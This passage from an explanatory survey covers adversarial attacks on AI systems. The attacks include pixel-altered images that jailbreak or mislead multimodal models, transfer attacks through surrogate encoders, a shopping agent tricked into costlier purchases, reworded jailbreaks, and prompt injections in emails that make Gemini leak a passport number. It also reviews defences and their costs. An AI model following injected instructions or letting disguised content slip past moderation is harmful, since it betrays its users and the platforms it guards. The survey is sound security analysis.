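Their experiment, which they first posted in 2023, was an early demonstration of what this allows. Using MiniGPT-4's weights, they altered a photo of a panda to make the model more likely to write 66 derogatory sentences. They then showed the model the photo together with 40 other harmful requests and checked by hand how often it complied:

| Input alongside the request | Attacks on identity groups | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
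|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photo | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Photo altered by up to 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Photo altered by up to 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Photo altered by up to 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Image with no limit on changes | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| 32 optimised text tokens | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

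The text attack could use any tokens and took about 12 times as much computation, yet it beat the most tightly limited image attack only on disinformation. Qi and colleagues caution that better search methods might narrow the gap. Their text attack used AutoPrompt, which GCG later outperformed by a wide margin. MiniGPT-4 was also poorly protected, since it complied with half of the requests about violence even when the photo was unaltered.

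These are jailbreaks. The altered panda image did not make the model misread anything, so the results provide little evidence about whether a capable model can still recognise a slightly altered photo.

### Misleading a model without access to it

Most multimodal models pass an image through a vision encoder, a network that turns it into vectors for the language model. The best-known encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained it on pairs of images and captions so that an image and a matching caption get similar vectors.

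An attacker can exploit this with two pictures, say a butterfly and a man asleep among cats. The search alters the butterfly photo, within the pixel budget, to increase

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

where u is an open encoder's vector for the altered photo and v is its vector for the picture of the man. A similarity of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. People still recognise a butterfly, but the encoder now represents the photo much as it represents a man in bed with cats.

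The attacker does all of this on surrogates that anyone can download, then sends the finished photo to a commercial model. If that model's encoder has learned similar associations between pixels and meanings, the language model receives information about cats and describes cats. Using several surrogates at once makes it less likely that the change depends on a quirk of one encoder.

### Tests on 24 models

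*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces O-Attack, which uses three CLIP encoders as surrogates for the target model. Earlier attacks compared only the encoders' final outputs, while O-Attack also compares vectors from several late layers. It uses these layers because they already represent an image's meaning and sometimes resemble the target model's layers more closely than the final layer does.

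They altered 1,000 photos by up to 16/255, each to resemble a different photo. Each target model described the altered photo and the photo it was meant to resemble, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Anything above 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives success rates for the ten models that Nie and colleagues class as frontier commercial models, alongside those of M-Attack, a 2025 method that used the same surrogates:

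| Model | M-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 80.9% |
| Grok (4.1 or 4.3) | 37.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 79.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 64.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2% | 84.7% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 62.3% |
| Step 3.7 | 17.0% | 70.6% |

Nie and colleagues give Grok's version as 4.3 in their results and 4.1 in their list of models. "Frontier" is also a generous description of some of the models, such as Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models. At least four of the ten models have openly available weights, but the attack didn't use them.

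Across the 14 other models, O-Attack succeeded 81.7% of the time, so the frontier models were only slightly harder to fool. It succeeded least often against ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite (49.2%) and most often against LLaVA v1.6 (95.5%), a small open model. LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder like the surrogates, which may matter more than its size.

The attack succeeded less often with smaller budgets. Its average success rate on six of the commercial models was 81.4% at 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. At 16/255, each colour value changed by about 9 levels on average. Some models' responses mentioned something odd about the image. Seed 2.0 called one altered photo "distorted, glitched", but still described the boats that the attacker wanted it to describe.

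### What counts as a success

Unlike the harmful output in Qi and colleagues' experiment, a changed description is a classic adversarial error, because the photo still shows a butterfly.

The success rate, however, leaves out errors that don't match the attacker's chosen picture. If a model mistook the butterfly for a bird, the attack would count as a failure. A description that mixes both pictures can still count as a success. When Nie and colleagues altered a photo of a toy fire engine to resemble geese on water, many models described geese beside a colourful dock or boat, apparently a trace of the toy.

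Their test with questions about the photos avoids both problems, because the questions have correct answers and they also measured accuracy on the unaltered images. The average accuracy of six commercial models fell from 60.7% to 16.1%, which is an attack success rate of about 73% by the usual formula. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 21.9%.

The same kind of error matters in content moderation, because someone can use it to get a banned image past a filter while leaving the image almost unchanged. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 whether images contained illegal activity, violence, or sexual or shocking material. GPT-5.5 detected 76.3% of the unsafe images before the attack and 9.1% after it. Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%.

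### A conflicting result for Claude

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) published a similar study, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, in October. Their method finds the areas of a photo that most affect a model's answers by covering parts of the photo with grey squares and checking how the answers change. It then concentrates the pixel changes in those areas, using eight open encoders as surrogates. One version does the checking on an open model, so it sends no queries to the target while building the attack. The other sends the target 121 queries per photo.

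They used 100 pairs of photos, again with a budget of 16/255, but counted a similarity score of 0.3 as a success:

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack, another 2025 method | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| New method, no queries to the target | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| New method, 121 queries to the target | 97% | 85% | 70% |

The results depend heavily on the threshold. At 0.5, the last row falls to 69%, 59% and 31%, and at 0.7 it falls to 45%, 40% and 11%. The looser threshold is still defensible. Three people judged 300 of the models' descriptions without knowing the automatic scores. By majority vote, they counted 77.7% as matching the target picture, compared with 79.3% for the automatic judge. The descriptions usually captured the gist but missed details. Even in the strongest version of the attack, only 13% to 22% mentioned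 or implied all three keywords for the target picture.

The two studies report different success rates against Claude Sonnet 4.6. M-Attack and FOA-Attack succeeded 9% and 20% of the time in the October study, but 42.8% and 50.2% of the time in the September study. The September study used the stricter threshold, so its rates should have been lower. Chance can't explain the gap either, because the margin of error around the 9% is only about 5% to 16%. With a budget of 8/255, no attack in the October study succeeded against Claude more than 5% of the time, whereas O-Attack succeeded 40% of the time in the September study.

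The studies used different surrogates and photos, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy shrank their photos to 224 by 224 pixels. Any of these differences might have affected the results, as might the way a service processes an image before the model receives it. Until someone runs both attacks on the same photos through the same service, Claude's apparent resistance in October is weak evidence that it is more robust than its competitors.

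Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also processed altered photos before giving them to GPT-5. On 50 photos, averaging neighbouring pixels reduced the attack's success rate from 94% to 56%, while JPEG compression barely helped. They didn't test an attacker who allowed for the averaging during the search, and such an attacker would probably succeed more than 56% of the time.

They then uploaded 100 altered photos to the companies' ordinary websites and report that 92% worked. This is higher than the 79% average in the main test, possibly because they chose which photos to upload. The result shows that any processing the websites apply does not reliably remove the changes.

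### Agents that buy the wrong product

When a model acts for someone, a wrong description can lead to a wrong action. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) built 200 shopping scenarios from Amazon, eBay and Taobao. Each showed an expensive item and a cheap one, with an instruction such as to buy the cheapest item. The attacker altered only the photo of the expensive item, by up to 8/255, and left the printed price unchanged.

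When the attacker had access to the weights, a nearly invisible change to the photo made an agent called Mobile-Agent-v2 choose the expensive item 82% of the time, compared with 4% when the photo was unaltered. Random noise of the same maximum size raised the rate only to 7%, so a test with random noise would have made the agent look almost immune. A visible "Best Deal" label worked 32% of the time.

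Qian and Kang also tested photos optimised on two open models on older commercial models. The attack succeeded 41% of the time on GPT-4o, 39% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 35% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the photos were optimised on only one open model, the success rates were between 9% and 13%.

For these figures, the models only had to choose where to click on a single screenshot, rather than complete a purchase. The attacker also knew the page layout, including where the product would appear, which an ordinary seller uploading a photo might not know.

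When the researchers inspected records of successful attacks, the agent had read the price but called the item good value in 45% of cases. In 30% it ignored the price, and in 25% it attached a neighbouring product's price to the item. An agent's stated reasons may not reflect what caused its choice, but the 45% figure suggests that an attack can succeed even when the agent reads the price correctly.

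Encoders trained to resist attacks lowered the attack's success rate from 82% to 58% or 53%. Checking the price separately before acting lowered the rate to 12%, but also reduced accuracy on unaltered pages from 96% to 88%. This check works because the attack doesn't change the printed price. Qian and Kang warn that attackers could target the text reader next.

### Why some attacks transfer and others do not

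The high transfer rates in the 2026 studies are surprising because two research teams reported in 2024 that image jailbreaks built on one multimodal model seemed to fail on others. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proposes the explanation that an attack on a model's input can transfer, but an attack on its internal representation transfers only if the other model arranges its representations in the same way.

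They illustrate this with two networks that always give the same output. The first turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and computes

score = w · φ(x)

The second uses the same numbers after a rotation, and its weights are rotated to match. Any change to x affects both scores equally. Now suppose an attacker adds the most damaging change directly to the first network's internal numbers. If the rotation is random, the same addition moves the second network's score, on average, by only about

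√(2 ÷ (πH))

of the original amount. With 4,096 internal numbers, that is about 1.2%, and half the time the score moves in the opposite direction.

Experiments fitted this account. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks on the pixels transferred between the classifiers, but attacks on their internal layers mostly did not. Attacks on a language model's internal vectors also failed on independently developed models. They did work on other models fine-tuned from the same Llama model, which had nearly identical representations.

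In many multimodal models, an adapter translates the image encoder's vectors into a form that the language model can use, and each model's adapter does this differently. Gupta and colleagues argue that an image therefore acts more like a change to the language model's internal state than like an ordinary input. When they optimised jailbreaks directly on the adapter's output vectors, bypassing the translation, the attacks did transfer between models.

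This suggests why changed descriptions transfer so much better than image jailbreaks. To get a description of cats, the attacker only needs the other model's encoder to represent cats, because that model's adapter will pass the information on correctly. A jailbreak may depend on an unusual pattern that makes one language model comply, and a different adapter can distort that pattern. Gupta and colleagues didn't test changed descriptions, so this is an inference from their account.

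Qi and colleagues' altered images did, however, increase toxic output in models other than the one they had attacked. Images built on MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic answers from 34.2% to 57.5% in InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model as MiniGPT-4, but only from 9.2% to 17.9% in a LLaVA model built on Llama 2. These were the largest increases across several limits on pixel changes, so typical transfer was probably weaker.

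### Similar encoders or weak reasoning

If the image encoder supplies the wrong information, a better language model may reason well and still give a wrong answer. The most direct evidence comes from *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), which compared versions of LLaVA that had the same language model but different encoders. Attacks transferred well between encoders of the same family but poorly between families. Sharing a language model made little difference to transfer.

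Qian and Kang found a similar drop in what they call a preliminary probe. Their attack succeeded 82% of the time on the CLIP encoder they used as a reference, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. Changing the encoder made the attack less successful but did not stop it. O-Attack, with twice the pixel budget and a different goal, succeeded 90.4% of the time on InternVL 3.5, which uses an InternViT encoder. Encoders don't have to be identical to share a weakness. Similar training data may be enough, as Ilyas and colleagues' work on fragile but predictive patterns would suggest.

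For commercial models, the evidence for this explanation is still indirect. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) notes that these models differ substantially in their encoders and training, and that outsiders can't easily examine their internal representations. Nie and colleagues measured how closely the surrogates' representations matched those of two open models, but they didn't measure this for GPT-5.4 or Claude. Their attack's success shows that the commercial models share some weakness with CLIP, but it doesn't show where in those models the weakness lies.

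More reasoning did not help GPT-5.5 in Nie and colleagues' test, where the attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%. Reasoning could still help if the altered image keeps enough of the original. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite described the altered fire engine as a "surreal, composite image" of a duck superimposed on a toy-like structure. It had information about both pictures, so it could, in principle, have warned its user that someone might have tampered with the photo.

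## Tests of deployed systems and records of misuse

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested two Claude models that Anthropic released in May and June 2026, using the interface for outside developers and without access to the models' weights. Fixed disguises, such as putting a harmful request into code, worked in at most 0.2% of attempts. Rewording the request in response to refusals worked about 5% to 9% of the time.

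### Fixed disguises and reworded requests

Franco started with 7,826 harmful requests on subjects from fraud to cybersecurity. An open model without safety restrictions wrote the attacks. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. The attacks were of four kinds:

- Fixed disguises encode the request, split it up or wrap it in a stock template such as an encyclopedia article.
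- Persuasion rewrites the request once, for example with an appeal to authority.
- Repeated rewriting revises the request after each refusal.
- Tree search writes several versions, keeps the most promising and develops those further, for up to three rounds.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
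| Repeated rewriting (only some subjects) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The table understates how well fixed disguises work, because it counts each of the six disguises as a separate attempt but a whole tree search as one. The disguises succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8. Even if each success was on a different request, only 1.0% of the requests got through, so tree search still did about eight times better.

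Fixed disguises are the study's closest equivalent to perturbations, since they change a request's appearance but not its meaning. But these are jailbreaks, so the low rates show only that the models' safeguards work against well-known disguises, not that the models read altered text correctly.

Attacks succeeded most often against the newest model, Fable 5.1, which came out in September. Across persuasion and tree search together, they succeeded 8.2% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 5.8% against Opus 4.8 and 2.7% against Fable 5. However, Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two. Persuasion allows only one try, so its success depends heavily on how well the attacking model writes, and better writing might explain part of the rise in its success rate from 0.42% to 7.63%. Franco considers the direction of the change reliable but not its size.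 One reason is that tree search on child-safety requests succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, which a stronger attacker wouldn't cause. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the rise came from the change of attacker.

Fable 5 also owed much of its good result to empty responses, which it gave to 44% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a response, tree search succeeded about equally often against both models, at 9.7% and 10.1%. An empty response prevents harm as well as a refusal does, but a model that often returns nothing may also fail people with legitimate questions.

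### Training Gemini on attacks

Google found a similar contrast between odd-looking text and ordinary language when it defended its Gemini models against prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which a user asks Gemini to do something that involves reading emails or calendar entries. One of these contains an attacker's instruction to send the user's passport number elsewhere. The attacker doesn't know the number or the user's exact request, so the attacker searches for an instruction that works on many invented users.

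Gemini 2.0 was almost defenceless. Building a highly successful attack on its Flash version cost less than $10. For Gemini 2.5, Google added adversarial training on successful attacks. Shi and colleagues then ran new searches against the trained model:

| Attack | Tool the attacker exploits | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-looking tokens | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Random-looking tokens | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |
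| Ordinary language, reinforcement learning | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Ordinary language, reinforcement learning | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Ordinary language, tree search | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Ordinary language, tree search | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |

Training stopped nearly all attacks that add strings of random-looking tokens, but attacks in ordinary language kept working. Tree search remained almost as successful on the calendar tool as before, probably because the training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

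Shi and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks built against Gemini 2.0, and the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. They write that, without the new searches, they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. The tests on ChatGPT had the same weakness because they reused examples made for BERT.

A filter for unlikely strings of text helped little. Even when it was strict enough to flag 1% of harmless texts, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, because an instruction in fluent English doesn't look unusual. A warning after the retrieved text not to reveal the user's private information worked much better. Tree search designed to get around the warning succeeded 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to share their details, for instance with a hotel.

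Shi and colleagues also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. This is evidence against the idea that models automatically become more robust as they become more capable, although the failure here is obeying the wrong person, not misreading the input. The tests left out the protections Google adds to Gemini in its products, so the products are probably harder to exploit.

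### What the developers' own figures measure

Developers publish test results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that prompt injections succeeded 0.1% of the time in one test and 56.87% of the time in another.

The 0.1% comes from a fixed set of 1,804 attacks, which the security company Gray Swan selected from public competitions. With 15 tries per scenario, the rate rose to 1.0%, compared with 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer. But participants had written the attacks for other models, and attacks tend to work better on their original targets. For that reason, Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions.

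The 56.87% comes from an automated attacker that had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios it was tested on. It had 200 tries at each and succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic describes this as a highly permissive test, since real attackers don't know the exact target and risk discovery if they keep trying. Neither figure therefore estimates how often attacks succeed in practice, because the first is too low for a determined attacker and the second is too high for a typical one.

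The second test also revealed an unexpected problem with layered safeguards, because a safeguard against one kind of misuse sent users' requests to a model that was easy to hijack. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, it passes the request to the older Opus 4.8. It passed on about 64% of the requests, and these included every successful attack. Attacks must therefore have succeeded on nearly nine in ten of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but that doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the classifier may have left it with the weaker attacks.

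Adding probes, which check incoming material for hidden instructions, reduced the success rate to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The success rate is more informative for a company whose agent faces one attempt, while the scenario count is more informative if the attacker can keep trying.

VentureBeat reports that in earlier tests of Opus 4.6 without safeguards, a single attack on an agent controlling a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts raised the figure to 78.6%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, about eight would have been enough to reach that level. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, as in the theoretical case where failures cluster in a few texts. The sample was probably small too, since 11 successes in 14 scenarios would give 78.6%, and Anthropic's later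 test of the same kind used 14 scenarios. In the coding environment, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded even with 200 attempts, so the setting mattered as much as the model.

Safeguards outside the model often make the largest difference. According to VentureBeat, they lowered the attack success rate against an Opus 4.8 agent using a web browser from 31.5% to 0.5%. In a different browser test, the rate for Fable 5.1 fell from 2.64% to zero. But Anthropic built the attacks in that test against Opus 4.7, so they were not adapted to the safeguards.

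Hidden instructions also worked better than open ones in OpenAI's tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time when they came from the user and 3.77% when they were hidden in material such as an email or web page. The article notes that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in a real product.

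Comparing companies on such numbers is unwise. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on one type of connection to outside data, and reported the share of attacks that failed rather than the share that succeeded. Developers also have an interest in presenting their results well. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes outside researchers' complaint that the card gave little prominence to weaker protection against prompt injection, which it reported under a reassuring headline. The researchers saw similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

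Newer models have come out since. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November. But the security company PromptArmor says in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks succeed on models from every leading provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor's business depends on demand for protection, so its incentive is the opposite of the developers'.

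### Misuse on record

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines how people have actually misused generative AI, rather than what attackers could do in tests. The researchers collected media reports of misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. Removing duplicates and irrelevant reports left 191 cases, and two of the researchers independently identified the tactics in each.

In nearly nine out of ten recorded cases of misuse, people used the systems' ordinary abilities, mostly to imitate people or fabricate evidence, which took little technical skill. In one case, scammers used AI to impersonate an employee's colleagues on a video call and got the employee to transfer $25 million. Because they could deceive the employee directly, they didn't need to make a model misread its input.

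Marchal and colleagues found two cases of adversarial inputs, 11 of prompt injection and four of jailbreaking, all of them research demonstrations. Only two attacks on the systems themselves took place in the real world. One was FreedomGPT, a chatbot set up to produce uncensored content.

The other was Nightshade, a tool that lets artists change the pixels of their pictures, invisibly to people, before putting them online. A model that trains on enough of these pictures learns the wrong things. This was the only real-world use of tiny pixel changes in the collection. Artists used it to protest against the unauthorised use of their work, and it attacked a model's training rather than a finished model.

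Two cases out of 191 may understate how common adversarial examples are in practice. Journalists report harm that someone has noticed, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that covert misuse may go unreported. Adversarial examples are especially hard to notice, because when a filter lets through a message with "dwnbeat" in it, the result looks like any other mistake by the filter. The collection also covers only generative AI, so it would not include a spammer who fools an older classifier. The count does show that adversarial examples, unlike fraud, fake images and impersonation, were not a visible problem by early 2024.

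Incident databases can't easily be used to count adversarial examples. Marchal and colleagues mention three, including the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, and note that they tend to be broad and to focus on harms rather than on how people exploited a system. An entry about a fraudulent payment might not show whether the fraudster had altered an image to get past a check. For a count, the operators of filters would have to examine their own errors and publish what they found.

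Reports from 2026 describe more attacks on products in public use, but again these were demonstrations by researchers. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June the security company LayerX got several AI web browsers, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, to bypass their safeguards. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One target was Anthropic's agent for the Chrome browser. These demonstrations prove that the products are vulnerable, but they can't show whether criminals are exploiting the weaknesses.

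The closest thing to a usage record concerns a disputed jailbreak of Fable 5. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and said it found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. This is reassuring, but the review may have missed misuse that its methods could not detect. Franco's attacks got 620 answers from Fable 5 that the judges rated harmful. Both findings can be true, because an answer can be harmful without being dangerous in Anthropic's sense.

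### Where a small change would pay

Spam is the clearest case of small changes mattering outside the laboratory, since spammers have long misspelled words to beat filters. They gain whenever a message gets through, and can test wordings by mailing them to their own inbox. They see only whether the filter blocked the message, which slows a search but, as the attacks on BERT showed, doesn't prevent it. However, guessing at misspellings is much simpler than a gradient search, and the misuse records don't show how many spammers use automated searches.

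Fraud filters are harder to practise on because a scammer may get only one or two attempts before a bank freezes the account. The filter may also consider things the scammer can't easily fake, such as the account's history. Scams were the aim in 18% of the cases that Marchal and colleagues coded by goal. The scammers' tactics included impersonation, fake profiles and mass-produced content, but no adversarial inputs.

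People who post banned material have a strong reason to alter images to get past content moderation. They can make the changes on their own computers with the help of open models, then upload the images and see whether the posts stay up. In tests by Nie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 missed most unsafe images after such changes, so a platform that relied on it alone would be highly vulnerable. However, the researchers ran that test themselves, and the collection by Marchal and colleagues includes no real case of this kind.

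A student or job applicant benefits if an automated system gives a weak essay or CV a high score. They normally cannot submit hundreds of versions and compare the scores, as the attackers of reward models did, so they would have to practise on another model and hope that the changes transfer. It might be easier to hide an instruction to the grader in the document, which would be a prompt injection. The cases up to March 2024 again include no use of adversarial inputs to raise a grade or ranking.

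A seller whose product photo misleads shopping agents could profit from every customer who uses one. The seller controls the photo and can buy access to the same agents to practice misleading them. In Qian and Kang's price experiment, an altered photo could make an agent choose the more expensive item. That remains a laboratory result. Shopping agents were barely in use during the period Marchal and colleagues studied, so their records could contain little evidence about this kind of fraud.

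### What a success costs

Whether attackers do this on a large scale depends partly on cost. In a hypothetical case where each try costs $0.01 and 1% of tries succeed, an attacker spends an average of $1 (100 tries) per success.

Now suppose that the operator closes the attacker's account after every 10 failures, and a new account costs $5. An average success comes with 99 failures, which use up 9.9 accounts and cost $49.50. The total is $50.50, about 50 times as much as before. In general,

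cost per success = t ÷ p + (a ÷ k) × (1 − p) ÷ p

where t is the cost of a try, p the success rate, a the price of an account and k the number of failures that an account survives. With the same prices, the cost changes like this:

| Success rate | Tries only | Tries and lost accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.10 | $4.60 |
| 1% | $1.00 | $50.50 |
| 0.1% | $10.00 | $509.50 |

A scammer who earns $20 from each success would continue if each success cost $1 but stop if it cost $50.50. The model is equally vulnerable in both cases, but attacking it is no longer worthwhile at the higher cost. The table also shows why a model doesn't need to be perfect to be useful, since reducing the attack success rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the attacker's cost per success by about ten.

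An attacker can undo this advantage by reusing a wording that works or by practicing on a surrogate model, where the attacker loses no accounts to failures. If a wording that cost $50.50 to find then gets 1,000 messages through, each message costs about 5 cents. Suppose instead that an attacker spends $10 building an attack against an open model and 40% of the copies work on the real target. Each success then takes an average of 2.5 tries, 1.5 of them failures, and costs about 78 cents on top of the original $10. Transfer rates for altered photos in 2026 were often above 40%, so this is a realistic worry for images.

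### Rate limits, human review and layered checks

Rate limits work best against attackers who need many tries on the real system. Attackers succeeded against the Opus 4.6 agent 17.8% of the time with a single try, compared with 78.6% with more tries. But more than half of the successful tree searches against Fable 5 succeeded in the first of three rounds, and someone who has practised on a surrogate may need only a few tries on the real system. A limit also has to apply to something expensive to replace, because an attacker who can open new accounts for free loses only time when one is closed.

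Per-account limits do little against prompt injection. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows its instructions. Each agent receives only one suspicious email, so no single account looks unusual. An email provider would be more likely to spot the attack by looking for the same text across accounts. Once it found one successful copy, it could block the rest, and the attacker could no longer save effort by reusing the email.

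Human reviewers are useful because the changes that mislead models often don't mislead people, as with the misspelled film reviews. But it is hard to choose which posts they should check. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, of which 100 are attacks, and a detector flags 1% of the innocent posts, or about 10,000. As with the detector of replaced words, most of its warnings would be false. If each warning took 30 seconds to check, reviewers would need more than 80 hours to get through one day's warnings.

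Random checks wouldn't solve this, because a sample of 1,000 posts from the same million would contain one of the 100 attacks only about once every ten days. But they would reveal an attack that had become common, even one that the detector never flags. For agents, a better rule is to base requests for approval on the action about to be taken. Few shoppers want to confirm every click, but many would accept a question before a payment above a limit they had set. The question should show the original price and product, because a summary by the same agent could repeat its mistake.

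Layered checks add protection when an attack that gets past one is unlikely to get past the next. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they share a weakness, nearly 10% may. Two image models with similar encoders could therefore provide much less protection than two checks that fail independently. A second check is safer if it uses different information, such as a product's price read separately from its photo.

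Developers already combine different kinds of checks. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse certain requests, monitors the whole system with classifiers, analyzes usage afterward, and acts against people responsible for misuse. Anthropic uses one check on the material an agent reads and another on the actions it tries to take. If a hidden instruction gets past the first, the second may still stop the resulting payment or email.

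Adding a layer can also backfire, as happened with the requests that Fable 5.1's classifier passed on to Opus 4.8. Testing each part separately would not have revealed that problem. To learn how exposed its product is, a company therefore needs to let testers attack the complete system, including its fallback models, and tell them how the defences work. It should record how many tries and accounts each successful attack took, so that it can compare the effort required with what an attacker would gain.
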